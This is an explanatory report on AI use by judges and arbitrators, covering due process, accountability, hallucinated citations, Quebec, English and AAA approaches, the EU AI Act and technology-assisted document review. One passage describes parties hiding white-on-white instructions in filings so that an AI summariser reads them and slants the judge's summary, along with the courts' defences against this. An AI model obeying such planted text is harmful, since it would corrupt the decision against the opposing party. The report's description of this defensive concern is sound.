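# Accountability and due process when AI shapes legal analysis or ranks evidence

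## What a fair and accountable decision requires, and where AI enters a case

Courts and arbitral tribunals resolve disputes by hearing both sides, finding the facts, applying the law and giving reasons for the result. Lawyers, judges and arbitrators now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), which provides guidelines for US judges, defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Some tools sort documents by relevance. Others summarise a case file, search for earlier court decisions or draft text for a judge to edit.

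Courts' use of AI differs considerably between countries. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares three of them. Brazilian courts are developing their own AI systems for core judicial work, some Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, and US courts have mostly left the matter to local pilots and individual judges. These systems are attractive partly because they reduce repetitive work, since many case files run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few details. *JudgeGPT* also cites a report that some systems cut processing time by more than half, but that figure comes from IBM, which sells such systems.

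The rules of procedure are written for a person who reads the file, listens to the parties and writes down why one of them wins. When software does some of the reading or writing, a decision can rest on material the parties never saw, or the stated reasons may differ from those that led to the result. There may also be no person who fully made the decision.

### Judgments and arbitral awards

A judgment is the decision of a court. The judge holds a public office, and the parties normally have no say in who hears their case. The loser can usually appeal, asking a higher court to correct errors of law and, in many systems, errors of fact. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024), European human rights law does not oblige states to set up appeal courts, but where a state has them, the parties keep their right to a fair hearing there.

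An arbitral award is the decision of a private decision-maker whose authority comes from the parties' agreement, often a clause in a commercial contract. Many countries base their arbitration statutes on the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template that UNCITRAL (1985), the United Nations commission for trade law, wrote for national legislatures and amended in 2006. Under the Model Law, the parties may choose how many arbitrators to have and how to appoint them. If they cannot agree on a number, the default is three. A court or another designated authority can make any missing appointments.

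Courts enforce awards but review them far less closely than an appeal court reviews a judgment. Under the UNCITRAL text, a party's only recourse is to ask a court to set aside, or annul, the award (American lawyers call this vacatur) within three months of receiving it. The grounds are few: an invalid arbitration agreement, lack of notice or of a chance to present one's case, a ruling on matters outside the agreement, a wrongly composed tribunal or wrong procedure, a dispute that the law does not allow arbitrators to decide, and conflict with public policy. A plain mistake of law or fact is not among them. The commission's secretariat justifies these limits in its explanatory note by saying that parties who arbitrate have deliberately excluded the courts and prefer a quick and final result. Some countries allow broader review, including England, which permits appeals on points of law in limited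 circumstances.

This difference matters when an AI error, such as a precedent that does not exist, ends up in a decision. The loser can appeal a judgment on the ground that the court got the law wrong, but to challenge an award under the Model Law, the loser has to show that the same mistake amounts to a fault of procedure or offends public policy.

### The protections owed to the parties

Due process is the procedural fairness owed to parties: notice of the case, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker and a decision based on what the parties presented. The European Court of Human Rights reads Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the article on fair trials, as guaranteeing only procedural fairness, which it distinguishes from the substantive fairness of the outcome. So proving that an AI tool is accurate does not by itself answer a complaint from a party who had no chance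 to respond to the tool's output. Accuracy still has some relevance. The same court has rejected complaints from parties who never received a document when it contained nothing new and clearly did not influence the decision.

The right to be heard is a party's right to know and answer the material on which the decision will rest. It protects a party from losing because of a document or argument it could have rebutted. In court, Article 6 requires judges to send the parties relevant documents on their own initiative, and it is not enough that the parties could have consulted the file. In arbitration, article 24 of the UNCITRAL text extends the duty to any expert report or evidentiary document on which the tribunal may rely. The right also requires the decision-maker to consider what the parties submit, not only allow them to submit it.

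Equality of arms requires that no party be at a substantial procedural disadvantage to the other. It guards against one side being able to see, test or present evidence when the other cannot. It does not require equal budgets, so a party does not breach it merely by owning better software.

The duty to give reasons lets the losing party see why the case failed and lets a reviewing court check the decision. Arbitrators must state reasons unless the parties agree otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights describes it as a "denial of justice" when a court gives no reasons or bases its reasons on a manifest error. Silence on an important argument can also breach the duty, even if the judgment is long, fluent and well organised. In *Aykhan Akhundov v. Azerbaijan* (2023), the national courts had annulled a man's title to property without addressing whether the claim against him came too late.

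Finally, the decision-maker must decide personally. Judges may delegate much of their preparation to clerks, and arbitrators to secretaries, but handing over the judgment itself, to a person or a tool, is improper delegation. The duty protects the parties' claim to a decision by the person whom the law, or their own agreement, put in charge. It has particular force in arbitration, where the parties choose a specific person as well as a procedure. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, the Quebec Superior Court stressed this point in April 2026 when it annulled an award full of AI-invented citations. It was the first such annulment on public record, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

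### Accountability in four parts

Due process concerns how the parties are treated, while accountability concerns who answers for the decision. An identifiable person must be able to explain the decision, and someone must be able to correct it or impose a sanction if it is wrong. A decision can have some of these four parts (an identifiable person, an explanation, correction and sanction) without the others.

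One requirement is an identifiable decider. Under the Model Law, arbitrators must sign the award. Judgments carry the name of a judge or a court. But a signature does not prove that the person who signed made the decision.

The stated reasons for a decision must also be the ones that actually led to it. Insincere reasons are an old problem, since a judge can reach a conclusion by instinct and look for justifications afterwards. AI makes this much easier, because a language model can produce a competent justification for either side in seconds.

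Accountability also requires a way to correct errors, whether by appealing, setting the decision aside or asking the same tribunal to fix a slip. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a later hearing can cure an earlier procedural flaw, but only if the reviewing body is independent, has full jurisdiction over the question and itself offers a fair hearing. A party also cannot challenge a tool's omission without knowing about it.

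The last part is a consequence for fault, such as professional discipline, a costs order, removal or loss of future appointments. It is separate from correction, which repairs the case for the party who suffered from the error, and it gives the next decision-maker a reason to check.

### How the tools work, and how they go wrong

Ferrari and her colleagues divide judicial AI into predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI finds patterns in past data and uses them to classify new items or estimate what will happen. Examples include document-ranking software and the scores some criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Generative AI produces new content in response to a request, or prompt.

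Most generative tools in legal work run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers train the model to predict the next fragment of text, and it then builds an answer one fragment at a time. Further training makes the answers more useful and more often correct, but a false sentence can still read as smoothly as a true one.

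A hallucination is AI output that presents something invented as real. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges, includes examples that judges described. One judge's law clerk wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question; ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. These anecdotes don't measure error rates, but they show that hallucinations can affect the facts of a case as well as the law.

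Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The software first searches a collection, such as a database of court decisions, for passages that seem relevant, then gives them to the LLM with the question so that it can write an answer from them. This makes fake cases less likely, and users can catch them more easily by following the citations back to their sources. But the search can miss the passage that matters, and the LLM can misdescribe a passage that was found. Jaitley and colleagues similarly say that access to real cases helps specialist legal tools avoid fake citations, but that errors such as a wrong summary of what a court held are harder to eliminate.

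Such errors reach a decision only if the reader fails to catch them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Researchers test for it by giving people faulty machine advice and counting how many follow it. One judge in the survey worried about missing some nuance when editing the work of human staff, and expected the risk to multiply with AI.

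*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal cases and finds that judges often override them, and that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review also separates three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with the tool than without it. A tool can predict better than a judge and still not improve decisions, because judges may disregard it. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to LLMs, since the review did not cover document generation. A judge can weigh a risk score against an impression of the defendant, whereas a drafted paragraph already has the form of the judge's own work.

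### One dispute, from documents to award

An invented case shows where these tools come in. Norwood Bakeries orders a line of ovens from Calder Engineering for £2 million, with delivery due on 1 March. The ovens arrive six weeks late, and Norwood claims £300,000 under a late-delivery clause. Calder argues that Norwood's plant manager agreed to the delay, and that in any case the delay cost Norwood nothing because the factory floor was not ready. The contract requires a signed document for any change to its terms. It also sends disputes to a sole arbitrator, though a case before a judge would go through much the same stages.

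The case begins with document collection. Norwood's lawyers gather emails and chat messages using software that removes duplicates, transcribes voice messages and suggests whose accounts to search. In January the plant manager had written to a colleague, "No rush on the ovens, the floor won't be ready till April." If the software suggests the purchasing department and omits the plant manager, this message never enters the case. Only Norwood has access to the accounts, so Calder cannot see that the message is missing, which puts equality of arms at risk.

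Suppose the message does get into the collection, along with 200,000 others. Nobody will read them all, so Norwood's lawyers use technology-assisted review (TAR), the use of software to classify or rank documents by likely relevance to a case. In a common version, lawyers label a sample of documents, the software scores the rest by their resemblance to the relevant ones, and the lawyers read from the top of the ranking until they decide to stop. Because the manager's message contains neither "delay" nor "extension", it may rank below the stopping point. Calder then loses part of its right to be heard, since it cannot present evidence it never receives. But software that compares meanings as well as words might instead rank the message near the top, when a tired person reading in date order would have missed it.

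The parties eventually file 3,000 pages, and the arbitrator asks an LLM to summarise the record, meaning the evidence and submissions formally before the decision-maker. The summary sets out Calder's first defence well but omits the second. If the arbitrator works from the summary alone, nobody will weigh the second defence, even though Calder filed it in time and in proper form. This threatens the second half of the right to be heard. The same technology can help the arbitrator find things in the record when used alongside it. One federal judge, quoted by LawNext, called AI "a huge time saver" for pinpointing specific testimony in a closed set of documents.

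The arbitrator must next decide whether an informal message can change a contract that requires a signed document. Legal systems differ on this, and the arbitrator puts the question to a research tool, which returns three decisions that neither party cited. The first does not exist, and a search in any law database will show this. The second is real, but the court held the opposite of what the tool's description suggests, and the arbitrator will discover this only by reading the case. The third is real, correctly described and helpful to Norwood. In many legal systems, however, decision-makers may do their own legal research but are expected to warn the parties before basing a decision on a point that would take them by surprise. If the award depends on the third case and Calder never had the chance to distinguish it, Calder's right to be heard has suffered even though the research was accurate.

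By now the arbitrator leans towards Norwood and asks the LLM to draft the reasons. The draft includes a finding that the plant manager had no authority to agree to changes. The arbitrator had not thought of this, finds it persuasive and keeps it. If the arbitrator goes back to the evidence on the manager's role and reaches the same view, the draft has worked as a good clerk's suggestion would. Without that check, a finding that may decide the case has no human judgment behind it. The arbitrator may then have breached the duty to decide personally, and the stated reasons may not be the arbitrator's own.

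Review is the last stage before signature, when a person either makes the AI text their own decision or merely signs it. One danger is automation bias. Another is that a reader can check what a draft contains much more easily than what it lacks, and nothing in this draft points to the missing defence or the unread message. Checking the draft against the AI summary would add false reassurance, because the two would agree. Personal decision is again at risk, and so is the correction of error. Calder receives the signed award and has three months to apply to set it aside. It knows that it lost and that the award does not mention its second defence, but it does not know about the message, the summary or the origin of the finding on authority.

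### How common AI use is among US federal judges

Jaitley and colleagues provide the best available figures on federal judges' AI use. They drew a stratified random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, with bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges represented in proportion to their numbers. They sent the questionnaire in December 2025 and received 112 responses, a rate of 22.3%. Linna said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had used a random sample.

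Just over 60% of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and another 19.6% used one rarely. The most common use was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. The same share, two of the 110 judges who answered that question, said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5% used it to "inform decisions". Judges reported more research use by others in their chambers, at 39.8%, though several did not know how their staff used AI. About a third permitted AI use in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and roughly a quarter had no official policy.

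The headline figure is uncertain. When asked about tasks rather than named tools, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", although fifteen of them had just reported using one of the tools. The researchers, who had deliberately left AI undefined, attributed the discrepancy to oversight, infrequent use or both. Sampling error is about nine percentage points either way for a question on which judges split evenly. That margin does not account for nonresponse, a larger source of uncertainty, since nearly four in five of the selected judges did not answer. AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, or AI users may have preferred not to disclose their use, and the data are not enough to determine which. Only six appeals judges took part, too few to represent their courts.

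The survey also leaves out state judges, who hear most American cases, as well as arbitrators and practising lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that judges at a March 2026 conference described the courts as behind lawyers in adopting generative AI, but catching up. One magistrate judge had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

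## Deciding which tasks AI may do

A chief judge can decide for a whole court which tasks AI may do, an arbitrator can raise the question with the parties at the start of a case, and companies can settle it in a contract years before any dispute. There are three main positions. Quebec's courts keep AI out of legal reasoning, the assessment of evidence and the outcome. The English judiciary and several arbitration bodies accept AI as an assistant, as long as the decision-maker checks its output and keeps control. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US provider of arbitration, lets software draft the award if both parties agree, and a human arbitrator then revises and signs it.

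### Keeping AI out of the reasoning

On 31 August 2026, the chief judges of Quebec's four judicial courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, signed joint guidelines on generative AI (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*). The work had become urgent after La Presse reported in March that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used AI (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026).

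The courts' argument is mostly about the nature of judging rather than error rates. In their view, judging consists of deliberating, taking account of context, respecting people's dignity and bearing moral responsibility for the result. They argue that generative AI has no judgment or conscience, cannot be held to account and cannot explain its reasoning in the legal sense. A more accurate model would still have these limitations. In their announcement, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief judges concluded that AI cannot perform the act of judging "even in part".

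The guidelines tell judges not to use AI for substantive legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of the analysis. Judges should also not use it to find outside information that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. The test for doubtful cases is that judges must not use AI if the purpose *or the effect* is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or the relevance of facts, or formulate the reasons. Because effect counts, a judge who only wanted a summary can still break this rule if the summary steers the decision.

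Judges may still use AI for what the courts call accessory work: correcting or translating the judge's own writing (though not draft judgments), arranging events that the judge has already identified into a chronology, finding information in a specified document, and summarising testimony in a strictly descriptive way. The courts justify this list by distinguishing descriptive from normative selection. Descriptive selection reports who said or wrote what, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. AI may help with this, but not with normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible.

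This distinction is hard to apply because any summary leaves something out, which implies that the omitted material mattered less. As a safeguard, the courts require judges to check everything the tool produces against their notes, the recording or the original document. The courts concede that this can cancel out the time saved.

The confidentiality rules further limit the tasks AI may do. Judges should not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case or legally protected information, and according to the checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material from deliberations falls outside these categories. The courts also advise against submitting recordings until they have evaluated a tool for that purpose. So although judges may in principle ask for a summary of a witness's testimony, they may have little material they can safely give the tool.

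Despite phrases such as "must not", the guidelines are recommendations, and the checklist is optional. The guidelines also allow for tools that the courts have tested and approved. Twenty-two volunteer judges, about 11% of the Superior Court of Québec's bench, tried AI agents in their work between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework*, which set the rules for the pilot, likewise confined AI to supporting tasks and ruled out automating legal reasoning.

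### Assistance under the decision-maker's control

English judges have more freedom. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges and their staff in England and Wales and in some UK-wide tribunals. Its premise is that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. If they accept that and follow the guidance, there is "no reason why generative AI could not be a potentially useful secondary tool".

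The English guidance lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, along with transcribing meetings and other administrative work. It does not recommend AI for legal research, because AI is a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify, though it may remind judges of cases they would recognise. It also does not recommend AI for legal analysis, because the public chatbots of the time did not produce convincing reasoning. This objection weakens as the models improve, whereas Quebec's would apply however good they became. The English guidance also requires judges to always read the underlying documents, regardless of the tool's quality.

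Both sets of guidance address the risk of hidden text. A party can put instructions in white letters on a white page, which a person will not see but an AI tool will read. A judge who asks the tool for a summary may then receive one that the party has influenced. English judges are partly protected by their duty to read the document itself, and Quebec's courts tell judges to check the content, origin and format of party documents before submitting them to a tool.

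Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, also don't go as far as Quebec's position. Courts could use generative AI, but its output would never be binding and parties would keep effective access to a human judge.

In arbitration, professional bodies and arbitral institutions have written most of the guidance, and it generally binds nobody unless the parties or the tribunal adopt it. Under the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) guidelines of 2024, arbitrators may not delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI or let it replace their own analysis of the facts, law and evidence, but they can still use AI to help prepare that analysis. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, in a 2024 guide, and the Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC), in a 2025 note, also accept AI as an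 aid and tell arbitrators not to hand over the decision.

The 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body based in London, accepts that AI can make a case more efficient and improve the quality of the decision. But it advises arbitrators not to let AI do legal analysis or research, interpret facts, or apply the law to them if this could influence a decision. Since nearly any legal research could influence a decision, a strict reading comes close to Quebec's position. The institute also supplies a model agreement and model procedural orders so that parties and arbitrators can settle the permitted uses at the start of the case.

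Supporters of this approach can point out that decision-makers have always relied on help. An arbitrator with 3,000 pages to read may understand the case better with a good index and a summary to check against the file. But it is hard to tell when such help starts to influence the decision, and arbitration lawyers had argued about that for years before LLMs existed.

### The tribunal secretary comparison

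Arbitrators often appoint a tribunal secretary, usually a junior lawyer, to organise papers, summarise submissions and prepare drafts. The leading English case on how much a secretary may do is *P v Q* (2017). A party to a London arbitration learned of the secretary's role when the tribunal's chairman mistakenly sent its law firm an email asking the secretary for a reaction to that party's latest letter. The arbitral institution later removed the chairman for a different reason. The party then asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that they had left too much of three procedural decisions to the chairman and the secretary.

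Mr Justice Popplewell refused to remove the arbitrators. In his view, arbitrators must each exercise independent judgment, consider both sides' submissions and use reasonable diligence. They may have help with preparation, and even receiving a secretary's opinion does not prove that an arbitrator has stopped deciding the case themselves. But he thought it best practice not to ask a secretary for anything amounting to a view on the merits, which could inappropriately influence the tribunal. Falling short of best practice did not by itself justify removal.

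Sorting invoices by date is a task that a secretary may do, and the same reasoning covers using AI for it, but asking AI to recommend who should win means seeking a view on the merits. Judge Martin Sheehan also compared AI with human delegates in the Quebec ruling on the award with invented citations. According to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, he held that the arbitrator could not delegate his decision-making authority to a third party, much less to an LLM.

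In other respects, AI is quite unlike a secretary. The parties usually know who the secretary is and can object to the appointment or ask about conflicts of interest. A secretary can tell the arbitrator which documents went unread and can later give evidence about what happened. An LLM can generate an explanation on request, but the explanation is new text and may not describe how the LLM produced its earlier answer. An LLM has no career to advance or client to please, which removes one source of bias, but its training can introduce others.

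In *P v Q* the chairman asked for a reaction and knew he was getting one. But an arbitrator who asks an LLM for a neutral summary may receive a view on the merits without asking for it, because the order of the points and the choice of words can favour one side. A rule against soliciting opinions does not cover such a summary.

### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has built a procedure in which AI supplies the kind of view that the court in *P v Q* treated with suspicion. The AAA launched the AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Commercial disputes of the same kind now qualify too (AAA, *AI Arbitrator*). Cases that depend on the credibility of live witnesses are excluded (Mayer Brown, 2025).

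The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, govern the procedure. To bring a claim like the one over its late ovens, Norwood would describe the dispute, upload the contract and pay $2,500 on the AAA's online platform. Calder would have ten business days to accept. If it refused, the AAA would refund the fee. The case would then go to an ordinary human-run procedure if the contract already provided for AAA arbitration.

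If Calder accepted, Norwood would file its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, Calder would respond, and Norwood could reply, with ten business days for each step. When a party files an exhibit or authority, the AI describes it, and the party can correct the description. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider arguments or evidence outside these submissions.

The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose any reason to doubt their impartiality. If a party objects on a permitted ground, such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another.

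Next the AI writes a summary of the whole case, including the claims, each side's position, the main issues and a timeline, and both parties can comment on it. In the invented case from the previous section, an AI summary left out Calder's defence that the delay cost Norwood nothing. Under this design, Calder could point out the omission before anyone decided the case. This chance to comment is the design's best feature, because parties in an ordinary arbitration seldom learn what the arbitrator has understood until they read the award. A speaker whom Mayer Brown quotes said that parties often feel the decision-maker did not adequately understand their evidence or arguments.

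The arbitrator then reads the summaries and the parties' comments and edits the AI's list of key issues, which determines the structure of the legal analysis. The AI analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons, which may also set damages and allocate costs. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft and must normally finish within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties see only the signed award, not the issue analysis or the draft. They then have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

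The American Arbitration Association (AAA) makes a strong case for its AI arbitrator. Construction disputes produce many documents and repetitive questions, and some are too small to justify the cost of a normal arbitration. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), and experienced arbitrators and construction lawyers helped refine it. Nobody has to use it. The AAA says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the human arbitrator is ultimately responsible for finding and correcting mistakes, and that each award belongs to that person.

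The AAA tells the public that the AI does not decide cases on its own, but under rule R-2 the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". Whether the human arbitrator makes a new decision or simply confirms the AI's depends on how closely they re-examine the evidence. The law firm Travers Smith suggested that parties would want to know how often human review has confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. That figure would be better evidence of how the AI and the arbitrator divide the work than any description of the procedure.

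There is little evidence from real cases. The AAA's AI Arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it (Quinn Emanuel, *The AI Arbitrator*, 2026). *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported that month that many lawyers liked the idea but did not want to be the first to use it. The AAA says the tool makes cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it published those figures in October 2025, before the launch, so they came from testing.

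Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) also reports a more optimistic AAA estimate, that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. Under the current rules, two parties who use all their time would need 40 business days, or eight weeks, just to get from the claim to the final reply. The faster estimate is possible only if they file early or the count starts after the claim.

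The Canadian provider ADR Chambers (2026) launched an AI arbitration platform for small claims in August. It says that the AI makes findings of fact and law and "reaches a decision". A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound.

### What the parties can agree to

The argument for AI-drafted arbitration awards depends mainly on consent. Arbitrators get their authority from the parties, so it seems reasonable to let two companies choose a cheaper, more automated process. But an English or Quebec judge could not justify an AI-drafted finding by saying that both sides had agreed to it.

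The U.S. Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that governs most commercial arbitration, requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that this raises the question of whether courts must enforce an AI-assisted decision the parties agreed to. She doubted that courts would enforce an award if no human signed off on it. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. David Horton of the UC Davis School of Law warned that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal statute.

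Arbitration law elsewhere also limits what the parties can agree to. The UNCITRAL Model Law requires arbitrators to treat the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present its case, and the parties cannot contract out of this. French law on domestic arbitration allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator.

An agreement also covers only what the parties knew they were agreeing to. Norwood and Calder would accept an AI draft if they chose the AAA's procedure, but not if they chose a named engineer or retired judge in an ordinary clause. In the second case, an arbitrator who quietly used an LLM to write the award could not rely on their consent. (A later section covers what arbitrators must disclose.) Unequal bargaining power is another problem, because the AAA expects eventually to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where one side usually writes the contract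 and the other accepts it unread. The current rules reduce this problem by still letting a respondent decline the AI procedure when the claim arrives.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, unlike the guidance for judges and arbitrators, but it regulates AI systems and does not specify which tasks judges must keep. Under Annex III of the Act, a system is high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. This covers research assistants and tools that draft reasoning. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, final decision-making must remain a human activity.

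The EU AI Act does not classify purely administrative tools as high-risk, and its recitals give the examples of software that removes names from judgments and tools for communication between staff. Article 6 also exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, or prepare material for an assessment. A developer who wants the exemption must be able to show that the tool does not materially influence the outcome.

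The Act covers at least some arbitration. Annex III includes systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", and the recitals limit this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. The text does not name arbitration, but a binding award has such effects, so the natural reading includes it. It is less clear how the rules apply to a sole arbitrator who uses a general chatbot. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and the company behind a general chatbot may never have intended it for deciding cases. But a user who repurposes one for high-risk work can take on the developer's duties, which few arbitrators could fulfil.

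Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, including by helping users stay aware of automation bias. Courts and other professional users must assign competent people to oversee the system and must keep its logs. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Until then, the Act classifies judicial AI but does not require these safeguards.

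### Four tasks on the line between assisting and deciding

Translating evidence can settle a point the parties dispute, even though translation looks like the easiest task to delegate. Quebec's courts let judges use AI to translate text they have written themselves, apart from draft judgments, and a simple translation tool could often qualify as performing a narrow procedural task under the EU Act. But suppose Calder warned Norwood's French-speaking plant manager that the ovens would be late and he answered "d'accord", which can mean "agreed" or just "OK, I see". A tool that chooses "agreed" has resolved a disputed fact in Calder's favour, and an arbitrator who reads only English will not notice. Translating the message is assistance if the parties can see the original and argue about its meaning. Otherwise the choice of a word may decide whether Norwood accepted the delay.

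What a chronology includes depends on who picks the events. Quebec's judges may use AI to order events they have already identified, which is close to clerical work. The AAA's tool builds a timeline from the parties' submissions, so the AI selects the events and the parties check its selection. In the oven case, a timeline of "delivery events" would probably include the order, the 1 March deadline and the ovens' arrival in April. It could easily omit the manager's January message that the floor would not be ready until April, although that message is Calder's best evidence that the delay cost nothing. English judges may also ask for such a timeline, but they must still read the underlying documents, where they would find the message.

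Ranking exhibits by importance goes a step further, since the software estimates relevance directly. Quebec's courts treat this as normative selection, which only the judge may do. A judge there may ask a tool to find every mention of April in a document, but not to pick out the mentions that matter. The English guidance describes technology-assisted review as an established part of how lawyers handle disclosure, and has no specific rule about judges ranking exhibits. But it requires judges to read the underlying documents, which implies that a judge may use a ranking to decide what to read first, but not when to stop reading. A ranking that determines what goes unread is also hard to defend as merely preparatory work under the EU Act, because it can materially influence the outcome.

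AI is most clearly deciding when it drafts a finding on credibility. For example, the manager may state that he never agreed to a later date, while Calder's engineer states that the manager agreed by telephone. Quebec's guidelines rule out an AI draft on which of them to believe, and CIArb's advice supports the same conclusion. The AAA partly avoids the issue by excluding cases that depend on live witnesses, but its rules allow written statements, which can also contradict each other. If the AI's draft award accepts the engineer's account because the emails fit it better, the draft contains a finding on credibility, and the human arbitrator who reviews it will have heard neither man.

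## Ranking documents and measuring what the ranking misses

In American and English litigation, each side must usually hand over relevant documents to the other, including some that damage its own case. American lawyers call this stage discovery, and English lawyers call it disclosure. Arbitrators can order a narrower version. The party that holds the documents also searches them, so its own lawyers choose the software and decide when to stop reading. A relevant document that ranks below that point never reaches the opponent or the decision-maker. (Tools that select passages for the judge can hide evidence in a similar way, as the next section explains.)

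Lawyers first searched electronic files with keywords, which miss far more than their users expect. In a 1985 experiment, Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the files on a San Francisco Bay Area train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20% on average, according to Grossman and Cormack's *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020). About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results looked good to the people reading them.

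Having people read everything is not a reliable alternative. In a 2011 comparison by Grossman and Cormack, human reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, while technology-assisted review (TAR) found between 67% and 86%. The TAR figures come from two methods that did well in a US government testing programme. Most other methods in the programme did worse, so using TAR does not guarantee similar results.

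### How the software orders documents

Continuous active learning (CAL) is the best-studied method. It repeats a short cycle of labelling, retraining and re-ranking, which Cormack and Grossman set out in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015):

1. A lawyer supplies one relevant document, or writes an imaginary one from the description of what the case needs.
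2. The software adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant, to have something to compare with.
3. A classifier learns which words separate the two groups and scores every document in the collection.
4. The lawyer reads the highest-scoring documents and labels each as relevant or not.
5. The software adds these labels to its training examples, drops the random documents and starts again from step 2. The first batch contains a single document, and later batches grow by about a tenth each time.

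Logistic regression, a common classifier, estimates how strongly each word distinguishes relevant documents from irrelevant ones, then combines these estimates into the probability that a document is relevant. In the oven case, suppose Norwood's lawyers label a builder's email about the unfinished factory floor relevant. Words such as "floor" and "April" gain weight, and the plant manager's message ("No rush on the ovens, the floor won't be ready till April") moves up the list. If the lawyers think only about whether Norwood agreed to a delay, they may label the builder's email irrelevant, and the manager's message moves down.

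Retraining takes time, so the lawyers keep working through the old ranking until a new one is ready, according to *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026). They stop reviewing when very few of the top-ranked documents are relevant and those add nothing new or important.

Under CAL, a person reads every document that the party hands over, so the work grows with the number of relevant documents. In scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL), lawyers label only a sample, perhaps a few thousand documents, and the trained classifier scores the rest. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, show that the labelling effort grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of work. S-CAL also estimates how complete and how accurate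 the result will be at each possible stopping point. *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* (2018) points out that S-CAL gives up the adaptability of continuous learning. If a new kind of relevant document turns up after the sample is complete, the classifier cannot learn from it.

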